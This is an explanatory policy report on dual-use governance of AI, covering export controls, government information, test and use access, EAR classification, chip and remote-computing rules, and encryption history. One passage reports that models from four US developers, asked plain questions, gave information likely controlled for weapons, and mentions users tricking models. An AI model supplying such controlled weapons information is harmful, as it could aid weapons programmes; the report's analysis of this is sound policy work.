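# Dual-use governance of AI: limiting proliferation or guaranteeing government access to proprietary models

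## What the two approaches mean

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses or, more loosely, both ordinary and dangerous uses. Examples include lasers, navigation equipment, encryption software and nuclear materials. Governments have long limited who else can get such technologies, mostly through export controls. Since 2023, some governments have also sought access for themselves to the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They want the companies that build these systems to share information about them, let the government test them, and make them available for government work.

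Limiting proliferation means restricting who else may have a technology, while government access means that the state itself can see, test and use it. A government can do either without the other. A licensing officer who blocks a sale to a foreign buyer may know little about the product, and an official who has tested a product for a month may have no say over who buys it. People disagree about which approach does more for a country's security, and the answer depends partly on how fast AI capabilities spread regardless of what governments do.

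### Terms

Legal definitions of dual use vary, and what a rule covers depends on the definition it uses. The main US rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. BIS's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* defines a dual-use item as one that has civil applications and also applications in terrorism, military work or weapons of mass destruction. The EAR also cover some purely civilian items. The European Union's definition, in EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, covers items, including software and technology, that can serve both civil and military purposes.

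General-purpose AI fits dual-use frameworks badly. *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 brief from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, gives the main reason: the frameworks try to identify specific uses of a technology, and it is hard even to test a general-purpose model for its full range of uses. Some frameworks cover software for weapons development but exclude software that is "generally available to the public". When the brief was published, no widely accepted multilateral framework explicitly classed advanced AI as dual-use.

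A US executive order of October 2023 coined the term "dual-use foundation model" for a model that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, suits many contexts, and performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model also qualified if someone could easily modify it to perform well at such tasks. The definition depends on what a model can do, regardless of what its maker built it for. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 as an example of such a model.

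A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. GPT-4 was one in 2023. By June 2026, frontier models included Mythos 5 and Fable 5, both from the US company Anthropic.

Model weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training. They help determine the model's output in response to a user's input, according to NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. A model is proprietary, as Mythos 5 is, if its developer keeps the weights private and others can use the model only through the developer's service or under licence. A model is open-weight if anyone may download its weights. One example is Alibaba's Qwen, which is the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the London defence think tank RUSI.

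According to Just Security, a US law and policy journal, someone who holds a model's weights can run it without restrictions, modify it for harmful purposes, or study it to build a competitor. A customer of a proprietary service can do none of this, and the developer can close the account. The customer may still get dangerous output from the model, though. Just Security gives the example of a user in a restricted country who, without needing the weights, tries to make a US model write code for a missile guidance system.

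### Three kinds of government access

Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, split access to a model into three components: which part of the model someone can reach (weights, training data, outputs), what they may do with it (query it, inspect it, retrain it), and which group they belong to. Governments are one of several groups, and they seek three kinds of access. An official with one kind does not automatically have the others.

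Information access means that the developer is required or permitted to report facts about a model, such as how much computing power was used to train it, how the company guards the weights, and what its own tests found. Officials can then learn about models that are still in training and follow many companies at once. They cannot learn some of these facts any other way. Questioning a finished model, for example, will not show whether a thief could copy its weights. However, officials have only the developer's word for what it reports. In the EU, Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office request information and documents.

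With test access, officials run the model themselves, often before release. They can check the developer's claims and run tests that the developer cannot, such as tasks that draw on classified knowledge of weapons or network defences. Article 92 of the AI Act gives the AI Office this power, and the Office may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Test access produces findings about the model but does not entitle any agency to use it in its own work.

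Use access entitles a government agency to use a model. The agency can translate documents, repair software or plan operations with it while knowing no more than any other customer about how it was made. Use access also raises the question of which uses the company may forbid, which rarely comes up with the other two kinds. Anthropic and the US Defense Department fell out over this question as it applied to domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

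In the most extreme case, state custody of a laboratory, the state holds the weights, decides who may work with them and directs what the laboratory builds next, much as the US government ran its wartime atomic weapons programme. Custody gives the state all three kinds of access, as well as control over who else gets the model, so the two approaches merge. A government shareholding is far weaker, because a minority stake does not by itself give the government the weights. RUSI noted that President Trump and other US officials have favoured stakes in AI companies, following the 2025 deal for 10% of the chipmaker Intel.

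### One model under four rules

Suppose a US company finishes a proprietary model that finds flaws in software as well as a human expert does. The model could help a bank repair its systems or help a criminal gang break into them. The company plans to sell access to anyone who pays. Four legal instruments could apply, each with a different effect.

A duty to report would take effect first, during training or soon after it. The company sends officials a file on the model's training, security and test results. This tells officials that the model exists and roughly what it can do, which gives them time to warn others or ask questions. Nothing changes for customers, and the company releases the model on the planned day. The file won't mention the model's skill at finding flaws if the company's own tests missed it. US developers had testing and reporting duties under the October 2023 order until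 President Trump revoked it in January 2025, according to the law firm Linklaters in *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*.

A 30-day test would take place between the end of training and the release. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House executive order of June 2026, sets this period. It allows developers to voluntarily give the government a model for up to 30 days before it goes to other "trusted partners", the organisations that use it ahead of general release. Officials find out for themselves how good the model is at breaking software. The agencies that defend government networks get a few weeks' head start, and everyone else may wait that much longer. The order gives officials no new power to stop the release if the test goes badly.

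While a military contract is in force, the armed forces' specialists could use the model to find flaws in their own networks or an opponent's, within any limits the company has written into the terms. The contract does not by itself stop others, such as a criminal gang, from subscribing to the same model.

Export licensing bars a company from supplying foreign customers until it has a licence. It can also affect the company's own staff, because US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"). Applicants for an EU licence must name the end user, the country of destination and the end use, so the officer who reads the form learns a lot about the buyer but perhaps very little about the model. Export licensing does not affect domestic customers, including criminals.

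The effect of a licence also depends on what it covers. According to the Federal Register, BIS added a control in January 2025 on exporting the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models. The law firm King & Spalding pointed out that the control excluded open-weight models and closed models trained with fewer than 10^26 computing operations. A control on weights alone would not stop a foreign customer from using our company's flaw-finder through its website, which is the gap in Just Security's missile example. If the company had published the weights, a licence could no longer restrict access to them, but officials could download and test the model like anybody else.

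### Combining the two approaches

Because the two questions are separate, a policy can address either, both or neither. In 2024, the US agency NTIA compared three options in *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*: restrict the release of weights, allow unrestricted release but monitor the risks using information on both open and proprietary models, or accept and even promote openness. These options correspond to three cells of the table below. The June 2026 order belongs in the remaining cell, where a government both limits spread and seeks access.

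| | State access assured, or at least sought | No state access |
|---|---|---|
| Spread limited | US executive order of June 2026: government preview, then selected partners | US chip rule of November 2026: licences for remote computing power |
| Spread not limited | EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92: powers to request information and evaluate models | US revocation, in January 2025, of the 2023 order's testing and reporting duties |

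The chip rule is the clearest case of limiting spread alone. BIS (2026) issued it to stop companies from getting round chip export limits by renting computing power in third countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a licence is required when a data centre anywhere in the world provides more than a set amount of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country on the US arms-embargo list. Exporters must keep records of the checks that data centres make on their customers. The rule covers chips and the people who rent them, but does not let US agencies see the models those people train.

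The June 2026 order is harder to classify. Developers can decline to take part, and the order expressly rules out a licensing requirement, so the government can seek access but cannot count on it. The order limits proliferation only by giving the government a role in choosing early partners. Critics think companies are under more pressure than these terms suggest. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), called the framework voluntary "in name only", and RUSI remarked that a government can also compel companies to provide what they now offer freely. Under a bill before Congress, developers would have to give the National Security Agency 30 days with a covered model and would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, MeriTalk reported in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

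The cells contain policies, and a country can have several in force at once. The United States has had both the chip rule and the June order in force since 19 November 2026, when the chip rule took effect according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### What each kind of evidence can show

Legal texts show what a government may do, but they are poor evidence of what happened. The January 2025 control on model weights was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS later announced it would not enforce and then rescinded in November 2026. Until the rescission, anyone who read only the regulations would have thought the control was being enforced. Permissions can mislead in the same way. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, reported that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips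 for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, but that none had shipped as of that month. Some texts are also unpublished. The administration finished the testing framework under the June order in August without releasing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and it was still unpublished when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions* in mid-October.

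Cases show how a rule works in practice. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The company cut off all its customers to avoid the difficulties of complying. This case shows that a limit aimed at foreigners can shut out citizens too, but not how often that would happen or whether a company with better customer records would have had the same trouble. Public cases are also unrepresentative, since they tend to be disputes. RUSI observed that OpenAI, Google and others stayed largely quiet while they sought their own deals with the US security establishment. Agreements of that kind leave much less to study.

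Measurements of spread usually track the capability lag, which is the time between the first model with some capability and the first widely available model that matches it. These measurements cannot by themselves show how much export controls lengthen the lag, because nobody can observe the same years without the controls. If the lag is eight months, the controls may have added four of them, which might matter a great deal to people repairing software, or they may have added none. Researchers have to argue from indirect signs, such as whether the lag changed when the rules did. The size of the lag is also in dispute. RUSI called the usual claim of a lag of some months widely cited but "proof-challenged".

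Theoretical arguments can show which approach should work better under given assumptions, such as that a rival cannot build the technology alone, but not whether those assumptions hold. Kembery and colleagues surveyed research on model access in 2024 and found that, with a few exceptions, it relied on theoretical risks and benefits because data were scarce.

Tests by government institutes supply some of the missing data, but under artificial conditions. According to RUSI, developers concede that many of their own evaluations use harmless stand-ins for the real task and that results change with the tools around the model. Government tests before release have much the same problem. Even a good test result does not show whether access made anyone safer, because that depends on what officials did with the finding, which outsiders may be unable to check. The US testing centre, known until recently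 as CAISI, has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's, and has stopped publishing its research, as the Mexican broadcaster N+ reported in *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA*.

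## Legal texts: how dual-use law limits who may obtain a technology

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was one of the harshest dual-use laws the United States has written. It gave a new civilian commission ownership of fissile material, the fuel of reactors and bombs, and of the plants that made it. Information about making atomic weapons or producing atomic power was "restricted data" from the moment it existed, whether or not its author worked for the government. Even Britain, which had helped build the bomb, lost access. State custody also left private companies with very little to sell.

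Congress loosened the monopoly in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 because it wanted an atomic power industry. Companies could now own reactors if they held a licence and let the commission inspect them, and the United States could supply countries that signed an agreement promising peaceful use. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 rests on a similar bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them, and suppliers promised to sell them nuclear material and equipment only under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check how buyers use it. In 1974 India tested a device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on what they will sell and on what terms. They added a list of dual-use industrial goods in 1992, after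 inspectors found how much ordinary machinery Iraq had used in its bomb programme.

Nuclear law thus limited spread and secured access at the same time, since buyers of reactors also had to accept inspectors. Controls on other dual-use goods relied much more on the buyer's word. From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated these controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an informal body in Paris. Its members kept common lists of goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc, including industrial goods with military uses, and one member could block an exception that another wanted. CoCom closed in 1994. The looser Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996, with Russia among the founders. Its members still agree on lists, but each country decides which licences to grant, and none can veto another's sale.

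The current US statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gave the EAR a permanent legal basis after presidents had kept them in force for years with emergency powers. The act requires the government to identify and control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Officials must consider whether other countries are developing the technology, how a control would affect US development, and whether it would limit the technology's spread. BIS put artificial intelligence on its first list of candidate technologies in November 2018. Writing a rule was harder, because exporters must be able to tell whether a product is covered, and "artificial intelligence" describes too many products. In January 2020 BIS controlled one narrow kind: software for training neural networks to identify objects in satellite and aerial images. The broad controls came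 later and mostly covered chips.

### How the EAR works, step by step

Suppose a US manufacturer wants to sell servers containing Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used to train AI models, to a data centre company in Malaysia. It must first classify the servers. Each entry on the EAR's control list has an export control classification number (ECCN). The first digit gives the category (3 for electronics, 4 for computers) and the letter gives the type (A for equipment and components, D for software, E for technology, meaning know-how). Advanced chips are in 3A090 and computers that contain them are in 4A090. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), the main test for the top class of chips, 3A090.a, is a "total processing performance" (TPP) of 4,800 or more. The H100 has about 15,800. Items that are subject to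 the EAR but not on the list are classified as EAR99, and most of them can go to most countries without a licence.

The staff then check the destination, because the same item may need a licence for one country and not for another. These servers could once go freely to Malaysia in practice. Since November 2026 they have needed a licence to go there, as they do for about 45 countries in total by the count in Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

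The next two checks, on end use and end user, apply even where the destination is harmless. The EAR forbid unlicensed exports for end uses such as nuclear weapons, missiles and military intelligence. The seller is responsible for what it knows, and "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot protect itself by refusing to ask. For end users, BIS keeps an Entity List of organisations that need a licence for some or all items, including ordinary ones. In September 2025 it extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations, to stop those organisations from buying through subsidiaries. It suspended the extension that November after trade talks with China, initially for one year, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025).

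If any of these checks triggers a licence requirement, the seller applies to BIS unless a licence exception fits. The result depends heavily on the review policy. Legal 500 reports that applications to send advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates have a presumption of approval, and those for Malaysia get a case-by-case review. Direct sales to China mostly face a presumption of denial.

Deemed exports go through the same checks. The destination is generally the home country of the person who sees the controlled technology or source code, and US citizens and permanent residents are exempt. The rule matters to AI laboratories because many of their researchers are foreign.

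BIS can also bypass the lists by writing to a single company that a particular item, customer or use now needs a licence. Nvidia received such a letter about its A100 and H100 chips in August 2022, some six weeks before the public rule. Letters let BIS act quickly and on specific targets, but competitors and the public often don't know what they contain. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also went to one company.

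### Why published weights are outside the rules

These steps apply only to items subject to the EAR, and most published technology and software is not. The EAR treat technology or software as published if it is available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination, and posting it on a website that anyone can visit is enough. According to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, the exclusion exists because controlling widely available information would be futile and would hinder legitimate research and debate.

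A developer that posts a model's weights for anyone to download therefore removes them from the scope of the EAR. Nobody has to classify the weights or check who downloads them, and the developer generally needs no permission to publish them (the main exception concerns encryption). The exclusion depends on whether the developer published the weights, not on how dangerous the model is. If two companies each train a model that writes attack software equally well, and only one of them posts the weights, the EAR cover only the other company's model.

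Export controls can still apply to some open-weight activity. If a company downloads a published model, trains it further on its own data and keeps the result private, the new model is unpublished. A release may not count as published if the developer must approve each download or forbids users to pass the weights on. US citizens and companies also may not knowingly help foreign weapons programmes, even if the material they use is public. These restrictions do not affect an ordinary download. BIS wrote the exclusion for published material into its own regulations and could try to narrow it, but the encryption disputes of the 1990s suggest that it would face a challenge on free speech grounds.

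### Answers from a hosted model

Foreign users of a proprietary model receive only its answers. BIS has long held that supplying computing power as a service is not in itself an export, since the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. But an answer can contain controlled technology. The EAR and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for weapons and military data, both define technology by what the information is needed for, regardless of who or what produced it. Just Security concludes that both sets of rules already apply to model outputs.

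The evidence that models produce such answers is suggestive. The Law Reform Institute and a specialist in ITAR classification asked models from four leading US developers plain questions, without trying to bypass safeguards. Every model gave information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category of weapons. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were right. They have also kept the categories secret to avoid helping anyone repeat the exercise, so outsiders cannot check the classification.

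If the rules do apply, companies will struggle to follow them. The EAR and ITAR suit an exporter who knows what is being sent and to whom, such as an engineer who emails a drawing abroad. When a user in China gets a model to produce the drawing, the exporter is presumably the company that runs the model, although nobody there chose to send anything or even saw the answer. Civil penalties do not require intent, so the company might be liable even if the user tricked the model.

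The company would also have to classify each answer before the user saw it. A human expert can take hours to classify one document, and whether a licence is needed also depends on the user's nationality and location. In an example from Just Security, the same information could go to a Canadian in Canada without a licence, might need one for a South African in the United States, and could not go to a Russian in Russia. To establish location, the company usually has only the user's word or an internet address that is easy to disguise, and it has almost no information about nationality.

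The exclusion for published information does not cover everything a model produces. Much of a model's output repeats public text, but a model can also combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published. An answer to one user isn't a publication merely because the model is open to the public. Blocking every topic that the EAR and ITAR touch would be legally safe, but those topics come up throughout aerospace, electronics and advanced manufacturing, so the model would lose much of its value to legitimate engineers. Just Security proposes that agencies set strict expectations for the most sensitive technologies and looser ones elsewhere, and take into account what foreign models can already produce. Foreign staff who use unreleased models inside a laboratory are an easier case, because the laboratory knows who they are and can use defence contractors' methods, such as screening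 staff and logging what they do.

### Chips, from October 2022

Export law suits chips much better, since each chip is a physical object with a manufacturer and a delivery address. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes the rule of 7 October 2022, which placed export controls on advanced computing chips and the computers that contain them. The first version covered chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia then designed versions for China that exchanged data more slowly, so they fell outside the rule but kept most of their calculating speed.

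BIS closed this gap in October 2023. It replaced connection speed with performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. A weaker chip can now be controlled if it packs a lot of performance into a small area, because buyers could otherwise make up for weak chips by using more of them. The 2023 rule also extended licensing to more than 40 countries, to stop resale through third parties, and to companies anywhere with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. BIS repeated the headquarters rule in May 2026 guidance because some exporters might have thought it had lapsed, according to Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026).

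In January 2026, BIS loosened the controls by moving some chip sales to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (BIS, 2026). To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule names two chips that qualify: Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of 15,832, and AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of 20,919, just under the limit.

### The control on weights, and what is left of it

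BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule put the weights of closed models at or above the 10^26-operation threshold in a new entry, ECCN 4E091. Sending such weights to any foreign country would have required a licence unless an exception applied. BIS would have presumed approval for 18 allied countries and territories, listed in Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), and denial for everyone else.

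The rule also covered some models trained abroad. It did so through a foreign direct product rule, under which US law can cover the products of a foreign plant that depends on controlled US equipment. BIS treated a data centre as the plant and a model's weights as the product. A company that trained a large enough model in Singapore on Nvidia chips could have needed a US licence to send the weights to a third country, even if no American had worked on the model.

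Training compute is a practical test because a company knows roughly how many operations it has used before anyone has tested the model, but it is only a rough guide to danger. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) pointed out that almost no existing model then passed 10^26 operations and that developers had matched the abilities of large models with much less compute. They also argued that restricting weights was futile because an adversary could train a copy on a model's answers. This somewhat overstates the case, because such a copy imitates the original's behaviour, perhaps imperfectly, whereas stealing the weights gives the adversary the model itself. Their criticism of the threshold is stronger, and a fixed number becomes a less reliable guide as training becomes more efficient.

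The control on model weights was never tested in practice. Companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, and shortly before that date the head of BIS told enforcement staff to ignore it, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports. The formal rescission 18 months later removed both ECCN 4E091 and the foreign direct product rule for models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

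The control list no longer appears to contain an entry written specifically for the weights of general-purpose models. The general parts of the EAR still apply to weights that a developer keeps private. The developer would need a licence to send them to an organisation on the Entity List or for a forbidden military use, and BIS can still impose a licence requirement by letter. Without such a letter, a US company could probably send its best model's weights to an unlisted civilian company in China without a licence, but it would need one to send the same customer a single H100. Developers have strong commercial reasons not to give weights away, which may be why this gap has attracted little attention. Because of the gap, the secrecy of weights currently depends more on companies' interests and security than on export law.

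### Renting chips: the November 2026 rule

Much of the rented computing power that the chip rule of November 2026 targets was in South-East Asia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips in the years after the first controls. Some of those chips probably went to China illegally. Others stayed in those countries, and Chinese customers used them over the internet, which seemed to be legal.

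The central provision of BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), section 744.24 of the EAR, is an end-use control. A supplier needs a licence to provide advanced chips or servers for a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS's rule also requires a licence for almost any sale of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for diversion, unless the recipient has a US headquarters or parent and the exporter files monthly reports. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced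 chips made at foreign factories.

TPP measures how much arithmetic a chip can do in a second, adjusted for the precision of the numbers:

TPP = 2 × (peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which counts as two steps, hence the factor of 2. At 8-bit precision an H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion of these operations per second, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. At 16-bit precision the chip runs half as fast but the bit length doubles, so the TPP is the same.

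At 15,832 per H100, a data centre can let restricted customers use 757 of the chips, for a total of 11,984,824. The 758th would exceed the limit of 12,000,000. National Law Review's figures for other hardware show that fewer newer chips are needed to reach the limit.

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to pass 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
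| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

This threshold is low. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive more than twice as much, 26,900,000 TPP of chips a year, without a licence. A cluster of 757 H100s running continuously at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would take more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations that defined a controlled model under that rule. The new control therefore also covers customers who want to train much smaller models or run finished ones for the public, and BIS says it intends the control to cover both training and running models. However, TPP doesn't measure how long chips are used, so a customer just below the limit can run its 757 chips for as long as it likes.

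The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centres", which share resources and workloads over a network, so splitting chips between them doesn't avoid the threshold. A Chinese company might still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators and use each group for a separate job. The law firms' summaries also leave it unclear whether an operator should count its restricted customers together or separately. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the access that covered "companies" receive at a data centre, whereas Katten describes the threshold in terms of a single company.

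### What a data centre operator must do

The operator of a data centre outside the United States must first trace who owns and controls its customers, directly and indirectly, because a company registered in Singapore may have a parent in Shanghai. It must also find out whom each customer is working for, because a customer with no Chinese owners still counts if it is training models for a Chinese company or supplying models to one.

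The operator then adds up the TPP that these customers can use across its linked sites. If the total is above 12,000,000 and the service began before the rule was published, the operator needs a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or it may lose access to future exports. If the total is below the limit, the operator has to keep monitoring it. BIS treats a later increase above the limit as a new transfer of the chips, which needs a licence even though the chips haven't moved. WilmerHale notes that the duty falls on whoever has the hardware, including an operator that played no part in importing it, and that foreign data centres run by US companies are not exempt.

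Suppliers will also ask for proof of these checks, which they need for their own records. If the data centre refuses, the seller is presumed to know that the chips are for a restricted use unless the seller can resolve the doubt before shipping. This gives operators a commercial reason to cooperate even in countries where BIS would struggle to enforce the rule directly. Katten advises operators to include bans on restricted use and resale in customer contracts, along with rights to audit and to cut off service.

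The only exception covers systems that just rank or recommend products and content, such as those of online shops and social media companies. A system that generates anything new does not qualify, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. The exception is itself uncertain, because the rule's introduction seems to require a licence for such services after 90 days, as Katten points out.

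Some operators may already have violated the rule of October 2023, which required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" with headquarters in China. Many companies took this to mean chips that such an entity bought or received, but BIS now maintains that the phrase has always included chips in a foreign data centre if a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power. Because this test depends on the customer's share, it could apply to a data centre with far fewer than 758 chips. Holland & Knight quote BIS's advice that companies in violation should report themselves.

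Lawyers doubt whether BIS has the authority for all this. WilmerHale note that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over cloud access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. Congress has not passed the bill. Morrison Foerster call the bureau's claims about past data centre deals "contestable". BIS's best argument is probably that it is still regulating chips, which are clearly subject to the EAR, and that renting them out is a use of them. That argument is weaker against an operator who bought the chips lawfully years ago and has exported nothing since. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and has not yet explained how it will decide applications case by case.

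The rule's reliance on exports also leaves a gap. Chips in a US data centre have not been exported, and National Law Review concludes that the rule as written does not cover computing power rented from a US facility. On that reading, a Chinese company would need a licensed supplier for 758 H100s in Malaysia, but this rule would not stop it from renting the same number in Virginia.

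## Historical cases: encryption and satellite imagery

The United States has twice tried both to limit the spread of a commercial technology and to secure access for its own agencies. In the 1990s it restricted exports of strong encryption and pressed manufacturers to give officials a way to read encrypted messages. It has also licensed commercial imaging satellites, kept the power to stop them from photographing particular places, and bought many of their images. The encryption policy had largely collapsed by 2000. The satellite policy has lasted longer, although the government loosened its restrictions as foreign companies caught up.

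### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper might have to try. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

Governments once had a near monopoly on encryption expertise and used it mainly for military and diplomatic messages, according to *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study requested by Congress. By the 1990s companies needed encryption to protect payments, trade secrets and phone calls, but US export law still classed it as a munition. Americans could use any cipher at home, but companies could easily export only weak products, such as software with 40-bit keys, to ordinary customers abroad.

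The controls were meant to keep foreign messages readable. In a statement reproduced in the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a State Department official wrote that the spread of strong encryption products could make it easier for foreign intelligence targets to keep information from the US government. Limiting proliferation was therefore a way to secure access to other people's messages. The government did not need access to the technology, because the National Security Agency (NSA) could make its own ciphers.

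The 40-bit limit soon gave customers little protection. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, took about eight days, using spare time on his laboratory's computers, to break a message encrypted by Netscape's export browser. The National Research Council found that export controls had also reduced the supply of strong encryption products in the United States. It warned that the controls might help foreign competitors, because they had the skill to build good encryption.

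Software was also easy to move. Export rules covered source code on a disk but generally not the same code on paper. In 1997, supporters of PGP, an e-mail encryption program, took its source code out of the United States as printed books, and volunteers in Norway scanned the pages to rebuild the program.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed giving people strong encryption while preserving government access. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) described the Clipper chip, a device designed by government engineers to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, which the manufacturer would split into two parts and deposit in separate databases. To decode calls, police would need legal authorisation for a wiretap, normally a court order, which they would show to the keepers of both databases to obtain the two parts.

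To make this possible, the chip sent a short block of data with every call. The block identified the chip and contained the call's key, encrypted so that only someone with the deposited key could recover it. The cipher was stronger than many commercial ones, but it was classified, so buyers had to trust the government and a panel of outside experts it promised to invite.

Clipper was voluntary, so a criminal could buy a different product, and foreign customers had little reason to choose a telephone whose keys the US government held. The government tried to create a market by buying several thousand devices, and a presidential directive (White House, 1993) required the Attorney General to pay for them with money from confiscated property. When asked whether it would restrict other encryption if Clipper failed, the White House called this a "fundamental policy question" for a later review.

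In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the Clipper chip. The chip checked the block of data that the government needed to unlock a call with a code of only 16 bits, which has 65,536 possible values. A user could try random blocks until one passed, which took less than an hour on average, and then use the government's strong cipher to make calls that the deposited keys could not unlock. Few private customers bought Clipper devices anyway.

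### Export licences in return for access

The administration then used export controls as a bargaining tool. *Modifications to Encryption Proposal* (Deutch, 1996), a memorandum dated 15 September by CIA director John Deutch, set out a tougher licensing plan for products that gave officials no way to recover keys. Deutch wrote that Vice President Al Gore had asked for the change to reduce the harm to law enforcement.

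Gore announced the policy two weeks later. Under the White House's *Statement of the Vice President* (1996), companies could export 56-bit products for up to two years if they committed to building "key recovery" into future products. Key recovery meant that a trusted party, sometimes inside the customer's own organisation, could retrieve a key for the customer or for officials with proper authority. A company that submitted a plan and passed a one-time review would receive a six-month licence, renewable if it met its milestones. Companies could export products with key recovery regardless of key length. After two years, the government would again bar the export of 56-bit products without key recovery.

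The offer depended on the export limit, because a company that could already sell strong encryption abroad would have had no reason to promise anything in return. The government therefore could not relax the controls fully without losing its leverage. It also had to hope that foreign competitors would not sell the same customers strong encryption without key recovery.

The National Research Council had recommended a milder bargain earlier that year. It wanted to make 56-bit products easy to export if the vendor gave the government full technical specifications and reasonable help in understanding them. For stronger products, it proposed quick approval for sales to companies on an approved list that agreed to supply decrypted information in response to a lawful request. The council wanted to keep export controls because it thought they would reduce the loss to intelligence in the short term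 and "buy time" for agencies to adapt. However, it considered widespread private encryption inevitable in the long run and, on balance, good for security, because encryption also prevents theft, espionage and attacks on networks.

The council was more doubtful about giving officials access to keys. Nobody had run such a system on a large scale or shown that it would solve the most serious problems the police faced. The council recommended that the government try the system on its own communications first. Thirteen of the committee's 16 members had security clearances, and they concluded that the public could debate the policy without seeing classified material, even though the main benefit of the controls, the foreign messages that US agencies could still read, was secret.

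### The warning about key recovery

The next year, 11 cryptographers and computer scientists raised a more basic objection in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997). They argued that any system meeting the government's requirements would make its users less secure, however well it was designed.

Their argument starts from officials' demand for keys quickly, at any hour, and without the user's knowledge. US rules gave key holders two hours to respond. Somebody therefore had to keep the keys, or a means of recovering them, ready for use over long periods. That created a second route to the message, outside the user's control, which a dishonest employee could abuse. It also put many people's keys in one place, so a thief who would not bother to attack one company might attack the organisation that held the keys of thousands.

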